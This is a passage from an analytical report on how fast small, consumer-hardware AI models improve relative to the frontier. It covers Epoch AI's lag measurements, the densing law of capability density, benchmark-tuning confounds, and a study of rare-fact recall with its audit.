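The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and ratios such as "twice the ECI" are meaningless. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point lead is as large as the gap between those two models.

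Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The frontier for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. The same data include most of the models in the laptop series, so laptop models can be compared directly with the frontier.

In late April 2024, the best laptop model in the series, Llama 3 70B, scored 122.6 (90% range 117.3 to 125.6), while the leading frontier model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.6. Two years later, GPT-5.5 Pro led the frontier at 161.7. The data have no score for the original DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it probably falls between Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, at 145.0, and DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro, at 149.2. V4 Flash beat Qwen3.6 35B-A3B by four points on the Intelligence Index.

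On these figures, the best laptop model gained 11 to 13 points a year while the frontier gained 17. The gap grew from 5 points to between 12 and 17.

A later release may have closed much of that gap. DeepSeek's July 31, 2026 update of V4 Flash scored 154.4, about 8 points behind the leader at the time, Claude Fable 5. If the update is the same size as the original, antirez's method should fit it onto the same laptop. Laptop models would then have gained about 14 points a year since April 2024, compared with 15 for the frontier. That difference is too small to be meaningful, given the wide range for Llama 3 70B.

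The frontier has moved quickly, and laptop models have improved at about the same pace or somewhat more slowly. This evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that progress on laptops is unusually fast. The ECI scores also describe full-precision models, so they don't account for whatever performance a 2-bit copy loses.

### How Epoch measures the lag of a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one Nvidia gaming card with the best models of any size. It used four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Intelligence Index of the time, and LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

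The researchers first worked out how large a model each card could hold. They allowed 0.54 bytes for each parameter, 6.6 GiB for a context of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for the software that runs the model. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) By their count, the RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB available, which leaves 13.8 GiB for about 27 billion parameters. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB and can hold about 40 billion. They set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 era and 40 billion afterwards.

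They then chose the top models under each limit, fitted one straight line to those models' scores over time and another to the frontier's, and took the average horizontal distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

On July 29, 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which fits on the RTX 5090 and scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. At the frontier, OpenAI's o1 had reached 52 in December 2024, and o3-mini had reached 55 on January 30, 2025. The horizontal distance at a score of 53 was therefore six months, the time between the releases of o3-mini and the Qwen3 model.

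The first three measures overlap, because the Intelligence Index of the time included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Their agreement on six to seven months is therefore closer to one result than to three independent ones.

Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB of memory for 8,000 tokens of context. That is about five times what Llama 3 70B needs at the same precision, because that model shares keys and values. With the smaller figure, the RTX 4090 could hold about 38 billion parameters, enough for the 32-billion-parameter models that the study excluded from the RTX 4090 era. But reasoning models often write far more than 8,000 tokens, and Epoch AI notes that 20,000-token outputs would raise its context figure to 15 GiB. That would lower the limits to about 11 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 25 billion for the RTX 5090, which would rule out several of the leading models.

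Raising the limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters also means that this series includes some hardware progress, which the laptop series does not. Epoch AI lists better graphics cards among the causes of the trend, along with the growth of open models and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. The effect of the higher limit seems modest. DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models from January 2025 scored 41 with 32 billion parameters and 38 with 14 billion. In August 2025 the best model under the higher limit scored 53, while gpt-oss-20b, which fits under the lower one, scored 49.

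### What a lag says about speed

A constant lag means equal pace with the frontier, and a short formula shows why.

Suppose the frontier gains b points a year and the best model for the card gains d. The lag changes by

1 − d ÷ b

years for every year that passes. When d equals b, the lag doesn't change. When d is larger, it shrinks.

Epoch AI found such a difference on LM Arena, where models that fit on the card gained 125 rating points a year and frontier models gained 80. The formula gives −0.56, so the lag would have been shrinking by almost seven months a year. Had both trends continued, the smaller models would have caught up in about 22 months. A model that fits on a card is unlikely to match the best model of any size for long, so this projection is more a reason to distrust the slopes than a forecast.

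A lag alone also doesn't show how fast the models improve. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 ECI points at the older frontier models' rate of 6 points a year, and about 8 points at the later rate of 14. The best open models that fit on the card could stay seven months behind through both periods while their rate of improvement more than doubled.

Measured lags vary because new models are released at intervals. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal analysis by yaroslavvb (2026), counts the months since any proprietary model first reached an open model's score. It puts GLM-5.2, a large open model from June 2026, 3.4 months behind on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The same method gives 6.9 months on Epoch AI's ECI data. According to the analysis, a short lag does not mean that an open model is close to the current leader, since GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

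### Small models tuned to benchmarks

Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, so their lag in actual use may be somewhat longer than the benchmark results suggest. A developer can optimize for benchmarks without cheating, for example by training mostly on exam-style math and science questions, which improves the model more on those questions than on other tasks.

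The lag is five to six months longer on LM Arena, where people judge the answers, than on the three other measures, which fits this explanation. Individual models show the same pattern. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, scored 57.5 on GPQA Diamond, while Google's Gemma 2 27B, from six months earlier, scored 36. But Gemma 2 had the higher LM Arena rating, 1,286 to Phi-4's 1,258. In March 2025, QwQ-32B scored almost twice as high as Gemma 3 27B on the Intelligence Index, yet LM Arena's voters slightly preferred Gemma 3.

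Votes are an imperfect measure of ability too. People may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, although Epoch AI used ratings that adjust for style. Most visitors to LM Arena probably don't ask graduate-level physics questions, and developers can train models to win votes. So the two kinds of measure may reflect different abilities, with reasoning models better at hard problems and ordinary chat models better at conversation.

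A small model's lag behind the frontier can vary sharply between exams. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025, scores 61 on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, a level frontier models had reached only 11 months earlier. It scores 52 on MMLU-Pro, which frontier models had passed 17 months earlier, so its lag is six months longer on that exam.

Both the laptop series and the card series use the top scorer at each date, which makes the problem worse. Some models score above their real ability through luck or tuning, and choosing the highest score tends to favor those models.

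The best check would be private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. Open models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The comparison covers open models of any size, including many far too large for a consumer machine. If small models are tuned more heavily, as Epoch AI suspects, the difference between private and public results could be larger for them.

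Newer and more unusual tests also tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged by an average of four months on the ECI in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks, published in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of interpreting photos of IKEA furniture assembly. These figures again cover open models of any size.

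There is less evidence on long tasks. The research group METR measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In a comment on *How far behind are open models*, a reader cites METR's figure of 58 minutes for the open model Kimi K2 in November 2025, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released some eight to nine months earlier. Kimi K2 is much too large for a gaming card or a laptop, so the smaller models that fit on them probably lag further.

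Another commenter in the same discussion has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses to program with Qwen3.6 27B, partly because it needs close supervision, which forces the commenter to keep understanding the code. This suggests that the model can't be left to work alone for long. *The LLM Time Machine* describes the same model as tying or beating Claude Opus 4.5 on several hard benchmarks. Epoch AI's data don't include the 27B model, but they place its sibling, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, 5 ECI points below Opus 4.5.

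The true lag also matters for regulation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) argued that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which would complicate regulation. The lag measured on LM Arena, 12.4 months, is slightly longer than that. Regulators may have considerably longer for tasks that small models handle badly.

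### Snapshots from 2026

Epoch AI had not published an update of its consumer-card study by late November 2026, but its ECI data allow a rough extension. For each small model in those data that would have fitted on a gaming card, the table shows the first frontier model with at least the same ECI.

| Small model | Released | ECI | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
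| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

The lag varies between 3 and 15 months, with no clear trend. Some of that variation comes from the method. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, only 0.2 points below gpt-oss-20b, and counting it as a match would lengthen gpt-oss-20b's lag from 8 months to 11. Phi-4's 3-month lag seems to understate how far behind it was, given its poor results on LM Arena.

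The scores are also uncertain. The 90% range for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B runs from 142.1 to 148.1. It would be 16 months behind at the bottom of that range and 8 months behind at the top. About a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in spring 2026, but the data can't show whether it has grown since 2025.

Results on the Intelligence Index were similar that spring. Artificial Analysis noted in April that Qwen3.5 27B, even with reasoning turned off, matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier. At the end of the month, GPT-5.5 led version 4.0 of the index with 60 points and the best open models of any size scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best laptop model scored 47, which was 13 points behind GPT-5.5 and 7 behind the best open models.

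Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* covers almost exactly the models that fit on a gaming card. It ranks them on a new scale, the Progress Index, which, like the ECI, uses item response theory. On November 20, 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B led with 306, followed by Qwen3.8 27B at its highest reasoning setting with 303. Two models from the previous spring, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B, had 261 and 254.

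Small models clearly kept improving after the laptop article appeared. Their rate of improvement is harder to judge, because Epoch AI's September 1 data include neither of the two new leaders and the Progress Index can't be converted into version 4.0 scores. Applying the laptop article's method to the rise from 261 to 306 would give a doubling time of about 31 months, which is slower than Moore's law. The increase from 10.7 to 31 months comes mostly from the new scale, on which these models score in the hundreds.

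Tests on consumer machines would help settle what a local copy can do. *Local Model Performance on an M5 Max*, from the software company GitButler, compares the accuracy and speed of six local models on a 128 GB laptop with those of frontier models. The company's head writes that the local models did "surprisingly well". Repeating one fixed set of private tasks on the same laptop every six months would give a better series than either of the two discussed here, because it would include the losses from quantization and give developers less opportunity to tune their models to the tasks.

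## How many parameters a fixed benchmark score requires

The laptop and gaming-card series track the best score a fixed machine allows. Another way to measure progress is to count the parameters a model needs to reach a fixed score. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this in *Densing Law of LLMs* and concluded that the count halves about every three months, a trend they call the densing law. They work at Tsinghua University and at ModelBest, the company that makes the MiniCPM small language models. An extended version of the paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, puts the halving time at 3.5 months.

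At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls almost elevenfold in a year. A score that requires 30 billion parameters today, about as many as a 24 GB gaming card can hold at 4 bits, would require fewer than 3 billion a year later. A phone can run a model of that size.

### Calculating capability density

Two models of different sizes rarely get exactly the same score, so Xiao and colleagues compare every model with the same family of reference models. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number of parameters it actually has. If a 4-billion-parameter model does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

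The researchers began by training reference models in six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on ModelBest's training text for MiniCPM-3-4B. They trained each size on several amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and measured the loss on the benchmark questions. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better. Many benchmarks supply only a final answer, so the researchers had GPT-4o write out the reasoning for each question and included that text in the calculation. They then fitted

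L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the model gets bigger and the second as it trains for longer.

The next step links loss to scores. Most of the reference models are too weak for this, because they only guess at random on the tests. The researchers therefore measured the loss and score of larger, well-trained open models and fitted an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

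S = d + c ÷ (1 + e^(g(L − m)))

Here d is the score from guessing, d + c is the highest possible score, m is the loss at the middle of the curve, and g is the curve's steepness. They fitted the curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that it predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

To find a model's density, they run both formulas backwards, from score to loss and from loss to parameters, with D fixed at one trillion tokens. For example, suppose the two fits give these formulas, with N in billions and 0.10 as the data term at one trillion tokens:

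L = 0.40 × N^(−0.25) + 0.10

S = 25 + 75 ÷ (1 + e^(10(L − 0.35)))

The constants are invented, but the steps are the real ones. Suppose a new model with 4 billion parameters scores 70.

1. The second formula gives a score of 70 when the loss is 0.309.
2. Taking away the data term of 0.10 leaves 0.209. The size term, 0.40 × N^(−0.25), equals 0.209 when N is 13.3.
3. The new model performs like a reference model with 13.3 billion parameters, so its density is 13.3 ÷ 4, or 3.3.

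A reference model that really had 4 billion parameters would have scored 56.

The method extrapolates far beyond its reference models. The largest has 0.83 billion parameters and was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, but the formula has to describe models with tens of billions of parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the fit. If α in the example were 0.22 instead of 0.25, the result would be 19 billion instead of 13.3 billion. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

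### The trend and the record-setters

The 2024 preprint covers 29 open base models, which have gone through the main training on text but not the later training to follow instructions. It uses five benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for logic, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. The researchers took the scores from the developers' reports where possible. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024.

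The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

where t is the number of days since Llama-1. They found A ≈ 0.0073, so the density doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 = 95 days. The preprint's headline figure is 3.3 months, which seems to come from rounding A to 0.007. (A separate figure of 88 days adds progress in chips.) The published version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, and finds a doubling every 3.5 months.

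MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral's release, with about 35% of the parameters. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every 2.7 months, though this estimate comes from just one pair of models.

The line follows only the record-setting models because it is meant to show how small a model can be at a given date. Many developers aren't trying to make small models. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of 2024, but its density was well below the record. An average that included such models would also reflect how large developers chose to make them.

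A record can never fall, so a line through records fits well almost automatically. The fit's R² of 0.912 (1 would be a perfect fit) therefore doesn't describe how models in general have improved. As in the laptop and card series, an inflated score can also set a record, which then stands until another model beats it.

A record density at one size also doesn't guarantee the same density at another. At 3.5 months per doubling, density rises about 170-fold in the 26 months of the published data. If that applied at every size, a model with about 40 million parameters in April 2025 would match a record-setting model with 7 billion from February 2023. Tsinghua University describes equal density across sizes as the project's core hypothesis, for fully trained models that share the same manufacturing process. The assumption is useful for comparing models with a few billion parameters, but 40 million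 is far outside the range where it has much support.

### What happens near the top of a test

Running the sigmoid backwards becomes unreliable when a model answers nearly every question correctly. The curve is almost flat there, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in loss, and the size formula then magnifies it. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in the example:

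| Score | Loss | Size of matching reference model | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.36 | 5.3 billion | 1.3 |
| 70 | 0.31 | 13.3 billion | 3.3 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 52 billion | 13 |
| 90 | 0.16 | 1.6 trillion | 410 |
| 92 | 0.14 | 13 trillion | 3,200 |
| 95 | 0.09 | none | undefined |

A two-point gain would raise the density by about a quarter at a score of 70, but eightfold at 90. An eightfold increase takes ten and a half months on the published trend, and here a few lucky answers could produce it. At a score of 95 the calculation fails. It requires a loss of 0.09, but with a trillion tokens of training the data term alone contributes 0.10, so no reference model could reach the required loss, however large it was.

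The curve is also flat near the guessing score. Xiao and colleagues start their main series with Llama-1 because most earlier open models did not achieve meaningful scores on these tests. They say researchers will have to keep replacing the benchmarks as models improve. Each replacement changes the curve and possibly the growth rate.

The same formulas explain why rapid growth in density doesn't produce equally rapid growth in scores. In the example, doubling the 4-billion-parameter model's density from 1 to 2 raises its score from 56 to 65, but doubling the density from 13 to 26 raises the score only from 80 to 83.

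### Other counts of parameters for a fixed score

The *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), identifies the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a simpler measure that needs no reference models. In 2022 this was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. That 142-fold reduction in about two years is equivalent to a halving every 3.4 months, almost exactly the densing law's rate.

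But PaLM looks like a poor baseline because it had far more parameters than the benchmark score required. DeepMind reports that Chinchilla, which Epoch AI lists as a 70-billion-parameter model from March 2022, scored 67.5% on MMLU. Measured from Chinchilla, the required parameter count fell 18-fold, halving about every six months.

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at RAND, used many more models. He downloaded results for over 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For several score levels between 30% and 50%, he collected the models above that level at each date and took the 25th percentile of their sizes, the size that a quarter of them fall below. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. He found similar trends on the individual benchmarks.

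The 25th percentile is less sensitive than the record to a single unusual result, but it depends on which models people choose to upload. Suppose one 7-billion-parameter model and nine 70-billion-parameter models pass the threshold, so the 25th percentile is 70 billion. If users then upload nine lightly modified copies of the small model, the 25th percentile falls tenfold, to 7 billion, although the smallest model that passes has not changed in size. Leaderboards of this kind contain many such variants, so part of the measured fall may reflect the popularity of small models.

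Puri dates each model by the day a configuration file first appeared in its online folder. These dates matched the public release dates of the well-known models he checked, but if a developer later put a better version in the same folder, that version would look older than it is. Despite the January 2026 date, the "past year" probably ends around May 2025, when Puri accessed many of his web sources, and so largely overlaps with the densing law's data.

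Neither count uses the Tsinghua method. Both support the general finding that the model size needed for a given score has fallen quickly, but their close agreement on three and a half months is partly a coincidence, resulting from the starting points and definitions used.

### Density from longer training

Training a model for longer raises its density, because the calculation always compares it with a reference model trained on one trillion tokens. Suppose β in the worked example is 0.25 and someone trains the 4-billion-parameter reference model on 15 trillion tokens. The data term falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the score rises from 56 to 66, and the density rises from 1 to 2.1. This gain comes from using 15 times as much training compute with the same method. If the new model with a density of 3.3 was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, better data and methods would account for only a 1.5-fold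 gain.

Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute the rise in density largely to more training data and better data. They point out that Llama-1 had 1.4 trillion tokens of training and Llama 3 had 15 trillion. Epoch AI has figures for many models, including these four:

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (Llama-1) | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
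| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 554 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Llama 3 70B is about the same size as the largest Llama-1 model but took 14 times as much compute to train. Qwen2.5 32B has half as many parameters as that Llama-1 model and took six times as much compute. The table also helps explain the relatively low density of Llama 3.1 405B, which had far fewer training tokens for its size than the other two models from 2024.

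DeepMind's Chinchilla research found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Recent open models have used about 20 times that ratio, according to Epoch AI, and tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1x a year since 2022. The extra training makes sense for models that many people will run, because the developer pays for it once and every user then needs less memory.

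*A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats the link between density and compute as fundamental. It derives a density that rises by a constant factor each time training compute doubles, and suggests that Moore's law could drive that growth. But Moore's law alone is much too slow, because with compute doubling every 24 months, density would have to double about seven times for each doubling of compute. Bigger training budgets or better methods would have to make up most of the difference.

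Phi-3-mini shows that training compute is only part of the explanation. Microsoft trained the 3.8-billion-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens, and it scored 69% on MMLU, according to the abstract that Willison (2024) quotes. By the usual approximation, training took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, so Phi-3-mini scored slightly higher than Chinchilla with about an eighth of the compute. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes the advance entirely to the training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text.

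When a small model is trained on synthetic text, its training compute total doesn't include the compute another model used to generate that text. The total also omits the compute used for a larger model that serves as its teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves distilled models out of its analysis of training compute for this reason.

### Training aimed at the tests

Some of the measured density may come from test questions in the training data. Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-trained models partly to avoid this, since developers may train those on examples similar to the tests. But they concede that many developers now also add such examples during the main training, and they leave the resulting errors for future work.

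*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much models gain from training for a type of test, even without seeing its questions. It compared base models trained before November 2023 with those trained after, using 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

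The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the groups shrank to half a point on each test, too small to be statistically significant.

They also reproduced the gap using only older models. Those given the extra training beat those without it by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage at equal compute, but one appeared when the questions were rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This suggests that the newer models were better at answering that type of question and had not simply memorised MMLU.

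This is a bigger problem for the densing law than leaked questions. On MMLU and GSM8K, a newer small model would match an older large one after the extra training only if it had received about as much training compute. Any remaining gain in density would then come mostly from training a smaller model on more tokens, and better methods would contribute modestly at best. The study also examined five of the six benchmarks in Puri's average and found the same problem there.

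The result covers only models from before reasoning models became common, so it doesn't show how much of the later progress is real. Training a model to answer questions also benefits people who download it, if they want help with similar tasks. The result matters most when people treat density as a measure of general ability.

### Compressed models

Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that seem to matter least, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Either form of compression ought to keep most of the ability in fewer parameters, so one might expect it to raise density.

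Xiao and colleagues found that most of the compressed models they tested had a lower density than their originals. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-minitron-4B, which all derive from Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, which Google distilled from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density. The researchers suspect that the others did not get enough training after compression.

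Five models from two families are a small sample. A compressed model can also be useful despite its lower density. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has a density of 2, and a 3-billion-parameter version of it has a density of 1.5. The original performs like a reference model with 16 billion parameters and the smaller version like one with only 4.5 billion, but the smaller version may still be the best model that fits on a particular phone.

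Density counts parameters, not the bits used to store them, so quantization, the form of compression that laptop users rely on most, barely affects it. A 4-bit copy of a model has nearly the same density as the original. Puri lists quantization among the reasons that capable models now run on consumer devices, but he measures model sizes at 16 bits, so quantization can't have contributed to the tenfold fall he reports either.

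### What a parameter count leaves out

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active, and its density depends on which one is used. ModelBest's own MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, released in December 2026, has 15 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion for each token. Dividing by active instead of total parameters makes its density six times as high, which is equivalent to nine months of progress on the published trend.

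The total parameter count usually determines how much memory a model needs, though this is becoming less certain. IT之家's *面壁智能开源 MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B，在 AA-Index 中位列 20B 以下模型第一* (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B generates 30 tokens a second on an iPhone while occupying about 3 GB, less than half of what all its parameters would need at 4 bits. It does this by predicting which experts it will need and loading them in advance. Without a memory limit, it reaches 52 tokens a second.

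Later training can also improve a model without changing its size. Sina built VibeThinker-3B, described in The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, by further training one of Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter programming models in mathematics, programming and science. It performed about as well on competition mathematics as models 200 to 333 times its size. The densing law covers only base models, so it would not capture this improvement. A density calculated from mathematics problems would also be a poor guide to the model's factual knowledge, where it falls well behind the larger models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds no rise over time in how many rare facts models of a given size can recall.

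Reasoning models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the last model in the laptop series, often write at length before they answer, and a parameter count leaves out that extra computation. *OckBench* (2025) compares models by both accuracy and the number of tokens they use. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 82.5% of the problems right with 83,600 tokens at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5.4 got 82.0% right with 3,200 tokens at a medium setting. At two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek, with 13 billion active parameters, did as much arithmetic as a model with 340 billion would do in 3,200 tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.4, so this doesn't show which model used less computation, but DeepSeek's small active parameter count understates the computation behind its score.

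*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that larger reasoning models solve harder problems but don't give systematically shorter answers. The number of tokens in an answer therefore has to be measured separately for each model. Xiao and colleagues propose a future version of density that would account for answer length by replacing parameters with the computation a model uses to answer.

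Comparing each model with its successor of the same size avoids the reference curve. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) does this for 30 pairs of models from the same families. With reasoning turned off, the newer models scored 7.6 points higher while using about the same energy, which fits the claim that models of a fixed size keep improving. With reasoning turned on, they scored 1.3 points lower and used 6% less energy. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, scores should have risen clearly in both cases, unless the reasoning models were already close to the maximum score or their developers had chosen shorter answers over higher scores.

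## Abilities that still depend on model size

Smaller models have caught up quickly on tests of reasoning, programming and textbook knowledge. They have improved much less on tests of rare facts, where models from 2026 score only slightly better than models of the same size from 2023 and 2024.

The evidence comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI. Li's test has 1,400 questions about facts such as the year a little-known museum opened, or a computer scientist's research field and one of their papers. He sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by trying them on six models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly but Qwen 2.5 7B doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that all six models got wrong.

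A model's score is its average percentage of correct answers over the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points, and size alone explains 91% of the variation in scores.

### Comparing models of the same size

To see whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size, Li fitted

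score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂t

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. N is the number of parameters in billions and t is the release date in months. The coefficient β₂ is the number of points a model gains by coming out a month later, with its size held fixed.

The densing law implies a value for β₂. Under this law, capability density doubles every 3.5 months, so a new model should match one with twice as many parameters from 3.5 months earlier. In Li's data, ten times the parameters add 14.9 points, so doubling them adds 14.9 × log₁₀ 2, or 4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points every 3.5 months is 1.29 points a month, or about 15 points a year.

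The actual gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This rules out a doubling every 3.5 months for rare facts, but not slower progress. At 4.5 points per doubling, density would double in about three years at 0.13 points a month, and in about 14 months at the top of the interval. A doubling every 24 months, the pace of Moore's law, requires 0.19 points a month, which is well inside the interval.

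The estimate also depends on the choice of models and controls. Controlling for whether a model reasons before answering lowers it to 0.08 points a month. Excluding the six models with fewer than a billion parameters raises it to 0.20 points a month, which is just short of statistical significance.

Model families vary more than the average suggests. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 42.8, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5, and Gemma 4 31B, released almost two years after Gemma 2, scored 47.0. The densing law would have predicted a gain of nearly 30 points over that time. But Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 54.8, ten points more than the slightly smaller Qwen3 30B-A3B from the previous generation. Some of that gain comes from answering more often. On the fifth tier, the older model declined about half the questions, while the newer one declined only 15% and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones.

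Li ran the same kind of regression on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's test | rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | exam knowledge | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 |

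Models of a fixed size have improved faster on benchmarks that require more reasoning. SimpleQA results support the finding that improvement is slower on rare facts, but this evidence is weak because it covers only ten models. Some of the gains on the other benchmarks probably come from developers training models for those tests, so the true difference between skills and facts may be smaller than it appears in the table.

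### The audit

Two outside researchers checked the first version of the paper, from April 2026, and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by more than one researcher.

The auditors also found that the code replaced negative scores with zeros, although the paper said it kept them. Models lost a point for each wrong answer, so one that guessed badly could score below zero on a tier. Replacing these scores with zeros especially helped small models, because they guess more. It also distorted the paper's most widely shared results, its estimates of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. After the auditors removed the zeros and the flagged questions, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, with a 90% range from about 0.3 to 8.3 trillion.

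The result about release dates held up much better. The first version found a change of −0.10 points a month across 96 models, compared with a predicted gain of 1.17. The auditors repeated the regression with controls for developer and model family, without the reasoning versions, without the open models Li had used to sort the questions, and with both ways of scoring. The coefficient stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every case. A gain of 0.4 points a month would still double density about every 11 months, so these checks rule out the densing law's rate for rare facts but don't show that progress was zero.

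Li accepted the criticism. He replied that AI agents had produced the paper, the code and the questions in about four days, that nobody else had reviewed the work, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The results given earlier come from his revised version, which no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters, a range still too wide to be much use.

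*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* claims to falsify the densing law. The auditors think it shows only that the law doesn't extend to rare facts, which the law was never meant to cover. They seem right, because Li's own figures show models of a fixed size improving on MMLU, one of the tests the law is based on.

### Why facts need storage

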